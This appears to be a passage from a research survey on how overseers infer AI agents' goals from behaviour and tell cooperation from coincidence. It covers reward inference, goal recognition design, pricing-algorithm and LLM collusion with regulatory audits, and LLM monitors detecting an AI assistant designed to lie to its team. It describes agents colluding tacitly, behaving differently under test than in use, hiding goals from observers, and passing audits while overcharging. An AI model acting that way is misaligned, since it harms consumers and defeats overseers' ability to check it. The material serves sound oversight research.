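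*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) shows that noisy equilibrium play determines the reward when the players' behaviour supplies enough independent equations. Otherwise, the method returns every reward that fits. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), also about competitive games, treats the players' noisiness as unknown too. Doubling every reward and making the players twice as noisy leaves their behaviour unchanged, so the method fixes the overall size of the rewards in advance. The answer is then unique exactly when there are enough independent equations and the players do not choose all their actions equally often.

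These results suit pursuit and evasion better than cooperation, because a pursuer and its target have roughly opposite interests. But to use them, an overseer must already know that the agents are opponents, which was the original question about A and B. For agents whose interests may partly align, *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recordings of several agents, aims only to find rewards compatible with the behaviour. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* likewise tries to recover the full set of possible payoffs, and determines how many observations this takes. More observations make the boundaries of that set more precise but do not reduce it to a single answer.

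### Which ambiguities an overseer can ignore

Whether an ambiguity is harmless depends on what may change after the overseer has made a judgement.

| What the trace leaves open | If nothing changes | If surroundings or partners change | If the planner improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the rewards, or a potential added to them | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless if the agent looks equally far ahead |
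| How an average reward divides among random outcomes | Harmless | Matters | Harmless |
| Rewards in situations the agent never reached | Harmless | Matters | Matters if it can now reach them |
| A reward and planner that are both reversed | Harmless | Harmless | Matters |
| Selfish or other-regarding payoffs | Harmless | Matters | Harmless while the partner acts as before |

The first column is less reassuring than it looks because an overseer can rarely count on B's surroundings staying the same. They change as soon as A turns a corner or B catches up with A.

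Observing an agent under different conditions also provides evidence about its goals. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for a single agent with a known kind of noise, behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies this to a game in which the learner is a player whose moves put the other agent in different environments. The learner tries to infer only the strategically relevant features of the other agent's reward, not its exact values. Neither method would expose the perverse agent if the overseer did not already know how it plans, because it acts like the competent chaser in every environment.

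## What past behaviour reveals about new situations

An overseer who has watched B follow A down fifty corridors can expect it to follow A down the fifty-first without knowing why. Knowing B's goal becomes useful when something changes. If B moves to another building, or A stops in a dead end, an overseer who knows what B is after should be able to predict B's response without having seen it in that situation. Predictions also give people time to step in. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Chung, Niekum and Krueger, gives the example of a self-driving car about to run a red light.

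Such predictions are difficult both because rewards are ambiguous and because agents with the same goal may act on different beliefs. Bellot and colleagues worked out how far an agent's past behaviour narrows down what it will do in a new situation. They assume that the overseer can see the agent's decisions and how well each one turned out by the agent's own standard.

### Beliefs that fit the record

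Bellot and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a *structural causal model*, a list of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from other variables and hidden factors. To work out what would happen if someone set a variable by hand, one replaces its rule with the chosen value and leaves the other rules alone. The agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model, where utility runs from 0 to 1. The agent need not literally contain such a model, as long as its choices fit one.

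*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) provides some support for this assumption. It proves that any agent that can generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. But a model that is accurate in the situations where the agent learned it may be wrong in new ones.

An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of each possible decision match the real effects there. This might be a reasonable assumption for an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment. A grounded agent knows the effects of each decision but not necessarily why they occur, which matters when conditions change.

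The overseer doesn't know which causal model the agent uses, so it has to consider every model that fits the record. The *preference gap* between two decisions, d and d\*, is the expected utility of d minus that of d\* in the new situation, according to the agent's model. If some alternative d has a positive gap over d\* in every model that fits, the agent will not choose d\*. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a situation if the overseer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and *strongly predictable* if the overseer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety. If B has five options on a new floor and the overseer can rule out blocking A's way, it may not matter which of the other four B takes.

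### Five types of patient

In the paper's main example, a medical system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1. Hidden factors such as fitness divide the patients into five equally common types.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | Bad | Good |
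| 2 | Level 0 | Bad | Good |
| 3 | Level 0 | Good | Bad |
| 4 | Level 1 | Good | Good |
| 5 | Level 0 | Bad | Bad |

Treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two, so a system whose goal is to maximise the number of good outcomes prescribes treatment 1 if it cannot tell the types apart.

Now suppose a hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who were at that level already. But the record contains no information about how the other three types would do at level 1. The system might believe either of the following:

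| Patient type | Model 1, treatment 0 | Model 1, treatment 1 | Model 2, treatment 0 | Model 2, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | Good | Bad | Good |
| 2 | Bad | Bad | Good | Bad |
| 3 | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| 4 | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| 5 | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| **Good outcomes** | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both models reproduce the original record exactly, but with the second drug, a system using model 1 prescribes treatment 1 and a system using model 2 prescribes treatment 0. The two systems have the same goal, and no amount of additional patient data from the original population would show which model a system uses.

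### When the overseer can rule out a decision

The record still limits the success rates the system has to consider. Types 1 and 4 do well with treatment 1, so it must work for at least 40% of the new patients. Treatment 0 works for type 4 but not type 1, so its success rate is between 20% and 80%, depending on the other three types. Treatment 1's success rate minus treatment 0's could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Treatment 0 might also succeed for only 20% while treatment 1 succeeds for everyone, so treatment 0's rate minus treatment 1's could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are below zero, so the overseer can't rule out either treatment.

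The paper's first theorem generalises this reasoning to any change that fixes a set of variables at known values z. If the agent has no other information when it decides, the overseer can rule out d\* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z) × E_d[Y | z] > P_d\*(z) × E_d\*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d\*(z).

Here P_d(z) is how often the variables already had the values z when the agent took decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The left side is the average utility of d if every case the change affects turns out as badly as possible. The right side is the average utility of d\* if every affected case turns out as well as possible. For the two treatments, the left side is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the condition fails.

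Often the agent also sees some context c before deciding, such as the patient's heart rate. The condition then becomes

P_d(c, z) × E_d[Y | c, z] / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)) > (P_d\*(c, z) × E_d\*[Y | c, z] + 1 − P_d\*(z)) / (P_d\*(c, z) + 1 − P_d\*(z)).

The denominators are there because the change may also affect the context. For example, taking the second drug might change a patient's heart rate to c.

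When no pair of decisions meets the condition, Bellot and colleagues can always construct models that fit the whole record but imply different best decisions. The overseer therefore cannot identify the best decision from that record without adding an assumption.

Prediction is easier if the new situation was already common. Suppose 90% of the original patients had been at level 1, and treatment 1 had worked for 80% of them, compared with 40% for treatment 0. Treatment 1 would then succeed in at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of new cases, and treatment 0 in at most 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 46%. The overseer could rule out treatment 0, which makes the system strongly predictable because there are only two options. But overseers often worry most about situations that are rare in the record. Someone who has seen A in a dead end only twice has little basis to predict what B will do the next time.

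### Weaker assumptions

The theorem requires the agent to be grounded and to maximise expected utility, and the record to contain that utility. Bellot and colleagues also considered how much of the result holds if some of these assumptions are only roughly true, or if the overseer knows less about the change. The table gives the lower bounds on the two preference gaps in the medical example. A bound of −1 means that the record places no limit on the gap.

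| What the overseer can assume | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All the original assumptions hold | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| At least 90% of recorded good outcomes are also good by the system's own standard | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The system's own standard may be anything | −1 | −1 |
| In the new population, 90% of patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
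| Blood pressure will change in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The fourth row matters most for goal inference. If the overseer doesn't know how the system's own standard relates to the recorded outcomes, the system's past decisions don't limit its future ones at all. The last row is a general theorem that an overseer who knows which variables will change, but not how, cannot rule out any decision, however long the record is. This can easily happen in a group of agents, because a new partner is also a change in an agent's environment. The theorem applies, for example, when the overseer knows only that B will get a different partner.

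An agent may also fail to notice small differences between its options. The overseer can then rule out a decision only if the gap exceeds the smallest difference the agent reliably notices. In the case with 90% of patients at level 1, the gap was at least 0.72 − 0.46 = 0.26, so a system that overlooked differences of up to 0.3 could still choose treatment 0.

Extra knowledge tightens the bounds. Suppose the overseer and the system both know that, among patients of the same age, no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and the outcome. This rules out models that rely on such a factor, so the bounds become strictly tighter.

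### Fairness and harm

An overseer may also want to know whether an agent considers its decisions fair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues use definitions of fairness and harm that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Under the fairness definition, an agent regards a decision as fair to members of a group if, according to its own model, their expected utility would have been the same had they belonged to another group.

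An agent's behaviour provides no evidence about how it believes people would have fared had they belonged to a different group. If 70% of people in one group have good outcomes, the agent may believe that anywhere from 0% to 100% of the people in that group would have done well in the other. An overseer can therefore never conclude that the agent considers its decisions unfair, or even nearly fair.

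The paper's introduction makes the same negative claim about harm, but its theorem shows that behaviour puts upper and lower limits on how much harm the agent can believe it causes. Under the paper's definition, a decision harms someone if she would have been better off without it. In the original medical population, treatment 1 fails for 40% of patients, and treatment 0 succeeds for 40%. Treatment 1 harms the patients for whom it fails but treatment 0 would have succeeded. Going by these two rates alone, they could be anywhere from none to 40% of all patients. An overseer could therefore rule out a belief that treatment 1 harms half of all patients, but not a belief that it harms nobody.

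### How far the result reaches

All the limits on what the overseer can rule out depend on the agent being at least roughly competent and choosing something close to the best option by its own model. A system with confused beliefs about its training environment may do something that every model in the overseer's calculation excludes.

The record must also contain the results of every possible decision in every kind of situation. Bellot and colleagues consider this reasonable for an agent that explored for a while before settling on a course of action. But an overseer who has records only from after the agent settled may see it make the same decision every time, and then has no data on the alternatives.

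In another respect the result is pessimistic, because the bounds allow for every model that fits the record, however contrived. An overseer with good reason to think that model 1 is much more plausible than model 2 could reasonably bet on treatment 1, though without a guarantee.

### Watching the agent in several environments

Records from other environments can tighten the bounds. Suppose the overseer wants to predict what the medical system will do when doctors fix both blood pressure and diet. The theorem for several environments also lets the overseer use records from a trial that fixed only blood pressure, if the system is grounded in that trial too.

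Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an observer who can choose the environments in which the agent acts. Their problem reverses Bellot and colleagues' in one respect, because the agent understands each environment perfectly and the observer has to infer the agent's reward. They set out to remove the ambiguity that exists only because the observer has seen too few environments, leaving aside the harmless ambiguity about the size of the rewards.

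In one maze example, an agent always takes a shortest route to a square called x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a second square, y, and pass through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. The observer can move the walls to find out. In one layout, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. This shows that y is valuable to the agent and roughly how its value compares with that of x.

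An observer with complete control over where each action leads can recover the reward of every state to any desired accuracy. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. Many pairs fit into one environment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent gambles, the state is worth no more than the gamble. The observer finds the state's value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values for α, and can do this for all states at once.

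The number of environments needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. With 1,000 states and a permitted error of 1% of the range between the worst and best states, it takes about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to measure the others.

Few overseers have that much control. Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only place walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square was worth 10 to the agent and five others were worth 1. They scored the observer by its largest error on any square. With a single maze, the best combination of maze and inference settings they tried still left an error above 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, the error was about 0.27. Choosing mazes at random gave 0.97 at best, which the selective method matched after 16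 mazes. The simulated observer saw what the agent would do from every square. An overseer with only a trace of the squares the agent visited would learn less from each maze.

The method also relies on the agent knowing the layout. If B ignores a shortcut that would let it catch A, it may not want to catch A, or it may not know about the shortcut. Moving B to another building won't show which explanation is right unless the overseer knows what B has learned about that building. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) directly addresses generalising to new tasks, and notes that earlier work mostly aimed to reproduce an agent's behaviour in the environments where researchers had observed it.

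### Arranging an environment so that goals show early

An overseer who controls the environment can also change it so that agents with different goals take different routes sooner. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, proposed a measure for this called *worst-case distinctiveness*. It is the largest number of steps an agent can take along a best route to its goal while also following a best route to another goal.

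Their example is an airport where security staff want to know early whether a passenger is heading for the domestic or the international gates. It can be drawn as a small grid, with the entrance at S and the gates at D and I:

```
D . . . I
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . S . .
```

Passengers move one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Both gates are six steps away. A passenger can walk four squares straight ahead and still be on a shortest route to either gate, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If staff put a barrier directly in front of the entrance, every passenger has to start by going left or right. Each gate is still six steps away, but the first step now reveals the destination, so the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0.

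The warehouse owner could do something similar for the robots that head for the same charger. If the charger stood to one side of A's usual route, a robot that only needed power would turn off early, while a pursuer would stay behind A. This wouldn't distinguish a chaser from an escort, so the owner might also open a side passage through which B could cut A off, since only a chaser would have a reason to take it.

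Such changes are not always available. Keren and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of planning problem, requiring that no goal become harder to reach. Within 30 minutes of computing per problem, the method found an improvement in 47% of problems of one kind, but only 9% to 21% for the other three kinds.

The airport solution also depends on passengers taking the shortest route. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (2019), the same researchers let passengers take up to two extra steps. The measure rises from 4 to 6, because a passenger can spend the two steps wandering and still reach either gate within the limit. The single barrier no longer helps, and reducing the measure to 0 takes three barriers. The barrier also helps less if no sensor covers the squares beside the entrance, because nobody sees the first step, where passengers reveal their destination.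 An overseer of software agents would have the same problem if the tool call that distinguished two goals was not logged.

Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, dropped the assumption that agents act near-perfectly and instead used a model of how the agent actually behaves. This model can be a neural network trained on records of people's choices. A second network learns to predict the worst-case distinctiveness of a layout for such an agent, and the method searches for changes to the layout that reduce it. Experiments with human participants confirmed that the resulting layouts made people's goals easier to recognise. As in inverse planning, the overseer still has to supply the list of goals.

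An agent that knows it is being watched may deliberately keep its actions ambiguous, for instance by following the route to an innocent goal for as long as it can still reach its real one.

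## Telling cooperation from coincidence by testing responses

Moving a wall can show where one agent is heading, but finding out whether two agents are working together takes a different test, because their actions can match without any joint goal. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. Two coding agents that received the same bug report will edit the same files, and a trading program that copies another will buy whatever the other buys. Agents can even move together because they are in conflict, as in the tug-of-war that a graph network misclassified as collaboration.

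### Signs that go beyond correlation

Suppose A writes a program and B writes tests for it. Whenever A finishes a function, B soon adds a test for it. B may be cooperating with A, or both may be working through the same list of tasks in the same order.

An overseer can start by checking whether B adjusts to A. If A changes the order of its tasks and B's tests follow the new order, B is responding to A rather than to the list. But pursuers also adjust to their targets, and sellers to their competitors, so adjustment alone doesn't show cooperation.

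The evidence of cooperation is stronger if B sacrifices something for the joint result, for example by putting off its own tasks to test something that A needs urgently. Whether this is a sacrifice depends on how B is rewarded, which a trace may not show. If B gets credit for everything the pair finishes, it may lose nothing by helping A.

B's response is most informative when A stops doing its part. If A leaves a function unfinished and B was only following the list, B will go on to the next item. A cooperating B would still try to achieve the joint result, perhaps by finishing the function itself, reminding A, or withholding its own work until A resumes.

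### A chaser and a blocker

Biologists have often taken hunts where predators play different roles as a sign of advanced cognition, possibly including an understanding of the other hunters' intentions. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, tested whether simulated predators could learn to hunt this way without such an understanding. One, two or three predator discs chased a prey disc in a square area for up to 30 seconds. Each predator had its own neural network, which received the discs' positions and velocities and chose which way to accelerate. The network learned by trial and error, treating the other predators as part of its surroundings and not inferring their goals.

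In some conditions, every predator received a reward when any of them caught the prey, while in others only the predator that caught it did. Predators at least as fast as the prey had little reason to cooperate, because one alone almost always caught it. Tsutsui and colleagues therefore focused on slow predators, which had 80% of the prey's acceleration and rarely succeeded alone.

They compared where each slow predator spent its time with where the prey spent its time. A correlation near 1 means that the predator and prey spent their time in the same places.

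| Predators | Who gets the reward | Predator 1 | Predator 2 | Predator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | The catcher | 0.95 | | |
| Two | The catcher | 0.83 | 0.78 | |
| Two | Everyone | 0.65 | 0.01 | |
| Three | The catcher | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Three | Everyone | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

When only the catcher got the reward, both members of a pair chased the prey, so their movements looked alike. When they shared the reward, one chased while the other kept to a few places of its own and blocked the prey's escape. An overseer who took similar movement as a sign of cooperation would have mistaken the first pair for the cooperating one.

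A high success rate is a better sign, but not a reliable one. If one predator succeeds with probability h, then n predators hunting independently succeed with probability

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

For example, if one predator catches the prey in 20% of hunts, two independent ones should catch it in 36% and three in 49%. The slow groups did much better than this formula predicts, except for pairs in which only the catcher got the reward. But groups of three did about equally well with and without a shared reward. Even when each predator was hunting for itself, one would occasionally use the walls and the other predators' chasing to block the prey's path. A predator can benefit when prey flees from another predator, even if it would gain nothing from the other's success.

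To find out what the predators' decisions depended on, the researchers examined the last hidden layers of their networks. They plotted the activations in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. In pairs that shared the reward, the activations were arranged by how far each predator was from the prey, although the network's input did not include the partner's distance. The researchers then wrote two predators with fixed rules based on such distances. One either chased the prey or waited near the top or bottom of the area, depending on which predator was closer. The pair moved much like the trained predators.

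Dividing the roles therefore did not require a model of the partner's intentions. A division of roles can show an overseer that B takes account of where A is, but not that B knows or cares what A wants. The trained predators' rules also worked against prey that ten people steered with a joystick, so the predators' coordination was not limited to the prey they had trained with.

### Coordination in bits

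Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, put a number on this kind of adjustment. In his pursuit games, he measured how much information pursuers exchange merely through their positions. The best-trained teams could catch an evader that moved twice as fast as they did, while the other methods failed once the pursuers had less than 80% of the evader's speed. The best teams exchanged up to 0.375 bits per time step on average. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

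Such a measure can also reflect a common cause, since all the pursuers react to the same evader. The best teams gave stronger evidence of cooperation by exchanging more information as they became slower relative to the evader, when they needed each other more. The figure for the other methods stayed about the same.

Grupen also tested directly whether teammates depended on each other. He used agents designed to make decisions through estimates that people can read, such as which way a teammate is facing. When he overwrote these estimates, teams that coordinated did worse, which distinguished them from teams whose members acted independently. The test requires agents designed this way.

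His results also illustrate why it is hard to judge from a trace what an agent is giving up. Some teams learned strategies that favoured captures by one pursuer. If the team shares the reward, a pursuer that keeps driving the prey towards a teammate loses nothing by doing so, even though it looks self-sacrificing.

### Pricing programs and the forced price cut

Economists have developed the most thorough version of the response test, because they have long had to work out whether sellers who all charge high prices are colluding. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the two prices from the period before. The programs used *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit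 from every price in every situation. It updates one entry after each period and usually picks the price with the highest estimate, trying random prices less and less often. Nobody instructed the programs to collude, and they could not communicate.

It took them hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. The researchers then measured the *profit gain*:

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

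Competitive profit is what the sellers earn when each charges its most profitable price for a single period, given the other's price. Monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set both prices. The profit gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings, and 85% in the setting the researchers studied most closely.

The price record doesn't show why the prices are high. Each seller may just have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs kept output low, and so prices high, even when they had no memory or ignored the future. These programs cannot have been colluding, because a program without memory can't punish a rival's earlier price cut, and the threat of punishment can't deter one that ignores the future.

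The researchers therefore ran the same controls. Without memory, the programs' profit gain was only slightly above what the coarse price grid alone could produce. When the programs gave little weight to the future, the gain fell to 16%, and the grid could account for about 12 percentage points of that.

They then tested how the sellers responded to each other. Once both had settled, the researchers took control of one seller for a single period and made it cut its price to the level that would earn the most immediate profit. The rival cut its price in the next period. The first seller kept its price low too, although it was now free to choose. Both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the first seller's total profit.

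A drop in the rival's price after a cut would prove little by itself, because ordinary competitors respond the same way. But after the researchers imposed a small cut, both sellers went below the imposed price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as a punishment, and that a system merely drifting back to its usual state would not do it. In 92% of sessions, the sellers returned to high prices from every possible pair of starting prices.

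The sellers thus responded to a partner's departure by restoring the joint result, even though each program was built to maximise only its own profit. As with the two agents that maintained a shared library, the same behaviour can fit either selfish or unselfish payoffs. The forced price cut shows that one seller's high price depends on the other's, but not that either values the other's profit.

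Some researchers doubt that these programs learn to collude. Hartline and colleagues cite two studies. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the simulations in detail and found that they do not give sufficient evidence that such programs systematically learn collusive strategies. Abada and Lambin showed that seemingly collusive results can come from programs that have not explored enough. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues respond to another study, by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. They attribute the differing results to how the programs explore, and maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

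The forced price cut partly answers the objection about exploration. A seller that had merely overlooked a profitable lower price should have gained from being made to charge it, but nearly all of these sellers lost. The result doesn't show how often other programs would learn such strategies, or whether they would learn them quickly enough to matter in a real market.

### Language models that set prices

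Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) placed two language-model agents in a market like Calvano's for 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not suggest cooperating or mention that the competitor was also a program.

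The researchers did 21 runs with each of two versions of the instructions, using OpenAI's GPT-4. The profit version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The undercutting version mentioned that charging less than the competitor typically leads to more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit version led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. Some prices under the profit version were above the monopoly level, where both sellers could earn more by charging less, so skilful collusion can't be the whole explanation.

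In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when the two firms use different pricing programs.

To see how the agents responded to each other, Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period. When the competitor's previous price was 1 lower, the seller's next price was on average about 0.10 lower with the profit version and 0.02 lower with the undercutting version. The researchers considered this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

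This is weaker evidence than a forced price cut would provide. The estimate relies on price changes that happened to occur during the runs, and ordinary competitors would also follow each other's prices down. Fish and colleagues point out that price data show what happened but not the threats that deterred a seller from cutting its price.

The researchers therefore reset the simulation to an earlier period, replaced the plans in an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent set a price. The price rose by about 5% of the markup that a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. This shows that a concern about price wars contributes to high prices. But the test required access to the agents' notes and the ability to rerun the market, and an overseer with only a price record has neither.

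Sellers can cooperate without charging similar prices or even selling the same goods. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) examines markets with several goods, in which firms decide how much of each to sell. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that in such markets, language-model firms with a lasting memory can specialise in different goods, even without communicating directly. If firm A leaves a market just as firm B expands in it, an overseer may think A is losing to B when both are gaining from the division.

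*Institutional AI* also describes work by Affonso in which sellers and the platforms they sell on independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. Their strategies complemented each other, and consumers were worse off even though nobody had made an agreement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines markets in which the sellers use different language models.

### Auditing one seller's record

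A regulator can seldom force a real seller to cut its price, but it could test the pricing program in a simulated market. Hartline and colleagues warn that a program may collude in use but not in such tests, and compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They propose auditing the data the program records while in use.

Their audit tests whether each seller, taken individually, responded well to its own market. A colluding seller keeps its price above the level that would earn it the most at that moment, so it gives up some profit in every period.

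Suppose a seller has a cost of 1 per item, charges 5 and sells 10 items a day, for a profit of 40. If it had charged 4 while its rivals' prices stayed the same, it would have sold 18 items and earned 54. Its *regret*, the profit it missed, is 14 a day. More generally, Hartline and colleagues use

regret = the maximum over σ of the average of [profit at σ(p) − profit at p],

where p is the price charged in a given period. The rule σ assigns a replacement to each price, such as "charge 4 whenever you charged 5, and leave the other prices alone". The average runs over all periods. A seller counts as non-collusive if its regret shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

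A test of a seller's pricing should consider each price separately. In one of the paper's examples, a seller recognises customers who won't pay more than 0.50, charges them 0.30, and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. The seller does at least as well as it would by charging all customers any single price, so it passes a test that only makes this comparison. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66.

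The same feature protects sellers whose prices are correlated for innocent reasons. A hotel that charges one price on weekdays and another on weekends can pass the test if each price is the best for those days, even when its prices closely follow those of other hotels.

The audit is meant to catch behaviour like that of Calvano's sellers. Their high prices were close to the best long-run choice, because rivals would have punished a price cut. But the audit holds rivals' prices fixed within each period, so it counts the immediate profit the sellers gave up by not cutting prices. Hartline and colleagues regard high prices that depend on punishment as collusion, even if every seller acts in its own long-term interest.

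### How much data the audit needs

A sales record doesn't show what the seller would have sold at other prices. The audit therefore requires the program to choose prices at random now and then, so that every price is sometimes charged, and to record the probability of each choice. If a price had a 5% chance of being chosen, the audit counts the demand observed at that price 20 times, to make up for the occasions when the program chose another price.

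Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of periods is enough:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max / ε)² × (1/q + 1)².

Here k is the number of possible prices, p_max the highest price, ε the regret level being tested, q the smallest probability with which the program charges any price, and α the accepted risk of a wrong verdict. With 10 possible prices up to 1, a regret level of 0.1, a smallest probability of 1% and a 5% risk of error, T is about 1.7 billion periods.

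A shorter record may be enough in practice, because the formula's guarantee also covers unfavourable cases. But 300 periods, as in the experiment with language models, would be far too few with these settings. The test adds a margin of error to the estimated regret, so a seller with so little data would fail however well it had set its prices. Setting more prices at random would reduce the amount of data needed, but would also reduce the seller's profit.

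### What passing and failing mean

The regulator usually doesn't know a seller's actual cost, so a seller passes if its prices were close to the best possible for at least one cost the regulator considers plausible. Hartline and colleagues call this *plausible* non-collusion.

A seller that fails the audit may have colluded, priced badly or collected too little data, and the audit does not distinguish between these. Hartline and colleagues argue that pricing programs with low regret already exist, and that any good program can be adapted to collect the necessary data at little cost. A regulator could therefore require every seller to pass without heavily burdening honest ones. This is a reasonable defence of the audit as a rule for markets, but an overseer who wants to know whether two agents are coordinating still needs a test like Calvano's forced price cut to tell cooperation from incompetence.

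Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, reduced the number of competitive sellers that fail the test. Their version of the test no longer requires a program to charge every price, since a seller may have good reasons to avoid some of them. For prices without data, it assumes the highest regret compatible with the record. A seller passes if its regret is low even under this assumption.

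Sellers can also pass the audit while keeping prices too high. In the example above, charging 5 is a mistake if each item costs the seller 1. If the cost were 3, the seller would earn 20 a day at a price of 5 and only 18 at a price of 4, so 5 would be the better choice. A regulator who considers costs of up to 3 plausible would therefore not object to the higher price. Hartline, Wang and Zhang demonstrated this weakness with Q-learning sellers whose prices were above the competitive level. Measured regret was high when the assumed range of costs was narrow and accurate, but low when the range extended far beyond the true cost.

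They answer that the regulator should investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry. Sellers can also pass by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less. The 2024 paper replies that human sellers can already do both, and that the audit is meant to deal only with problems that algorithms add. This reply may satisfy a court, which in the United States generally looks for an explicit agreement between sellers, but it doesn't help someone trying to find out what the agents are doing.

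A pass also applies only to the recorded run. Hartline, Wang and Zhang estimate the regret of that run, not of the algorithm, so a program that passes against one competitor may collude with another.

Above all, the audit depends on knowing what a seller is trying to get. Sellers want profit, so the regulator only has to allow for differences in their costs. When A and B are writing code, the overseer doesn't know what either agent is trying to get, so it can't calculate regret. It can still pause A for an hour and see whether B takes over A's work, waits or carries on as before. If B waits, though, it may be only because it needs A's output.

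## Language models as overseers that read action records

Inverse planning requires a list of possible goals, and a pricing audit requires knowledge of what sellers want. An overseer can do without either by giving an action record to a general-purpose language model and asking whether the agent means harm. The model will answer for almost any kind of record, but its answers may be poor, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's were for animated scenes of agents competing over an object.

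*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tests this approach on a trivia game in which an AI assistant starts out helpful and then sabotages its team.

### An assistant that changes sides

The records come from an experiment that Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Lie*. Twenty-five teams of three students each played 25 rounds with an assistant. In each round, the students answered a multiple-choice question on their own and then saw the assistant's answer. They discussed the answers in a chat and divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and then everyone saw the correct answer.

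In the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. From round 11 on, it tried to lower the team's score. A program predicted how the students' trust would respond to right and wrong answers, and decided in each round whether the assistant should lie. When the assistant lied, it backed the wrong answer of the student who had been most accurate so far. It lied in 260 of the 375 later rounds, or 69%.

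Musaffar and colleagues gave these records to four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, all much older than today's best. The models saw how difficult each question was, which option everyone chose, how the students divided their points and what they wrote in the chat, but not the questions themselves. They then classified the assistant as malicious or harmless. The assistant was malicious in half of the ten-round and five-round records, so guessing would score 50%.

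| Rounds in the record | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | o3 | 82.0% correct |
| Ten | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% correct |
| Ten | GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% correct |
| Ten | GPT-4o | 51.2% correct |
| Five | o3 | 82.4% correct |
| Five | GPT-4.1 | 79.4% correct |
| Five | GPT-4.1-mini, no written reasoning | 50.0% correct |
| Five | GPT-4.1-mini, tuned | 82.6% correct |
| One | All untuned models | Called every round harmless |
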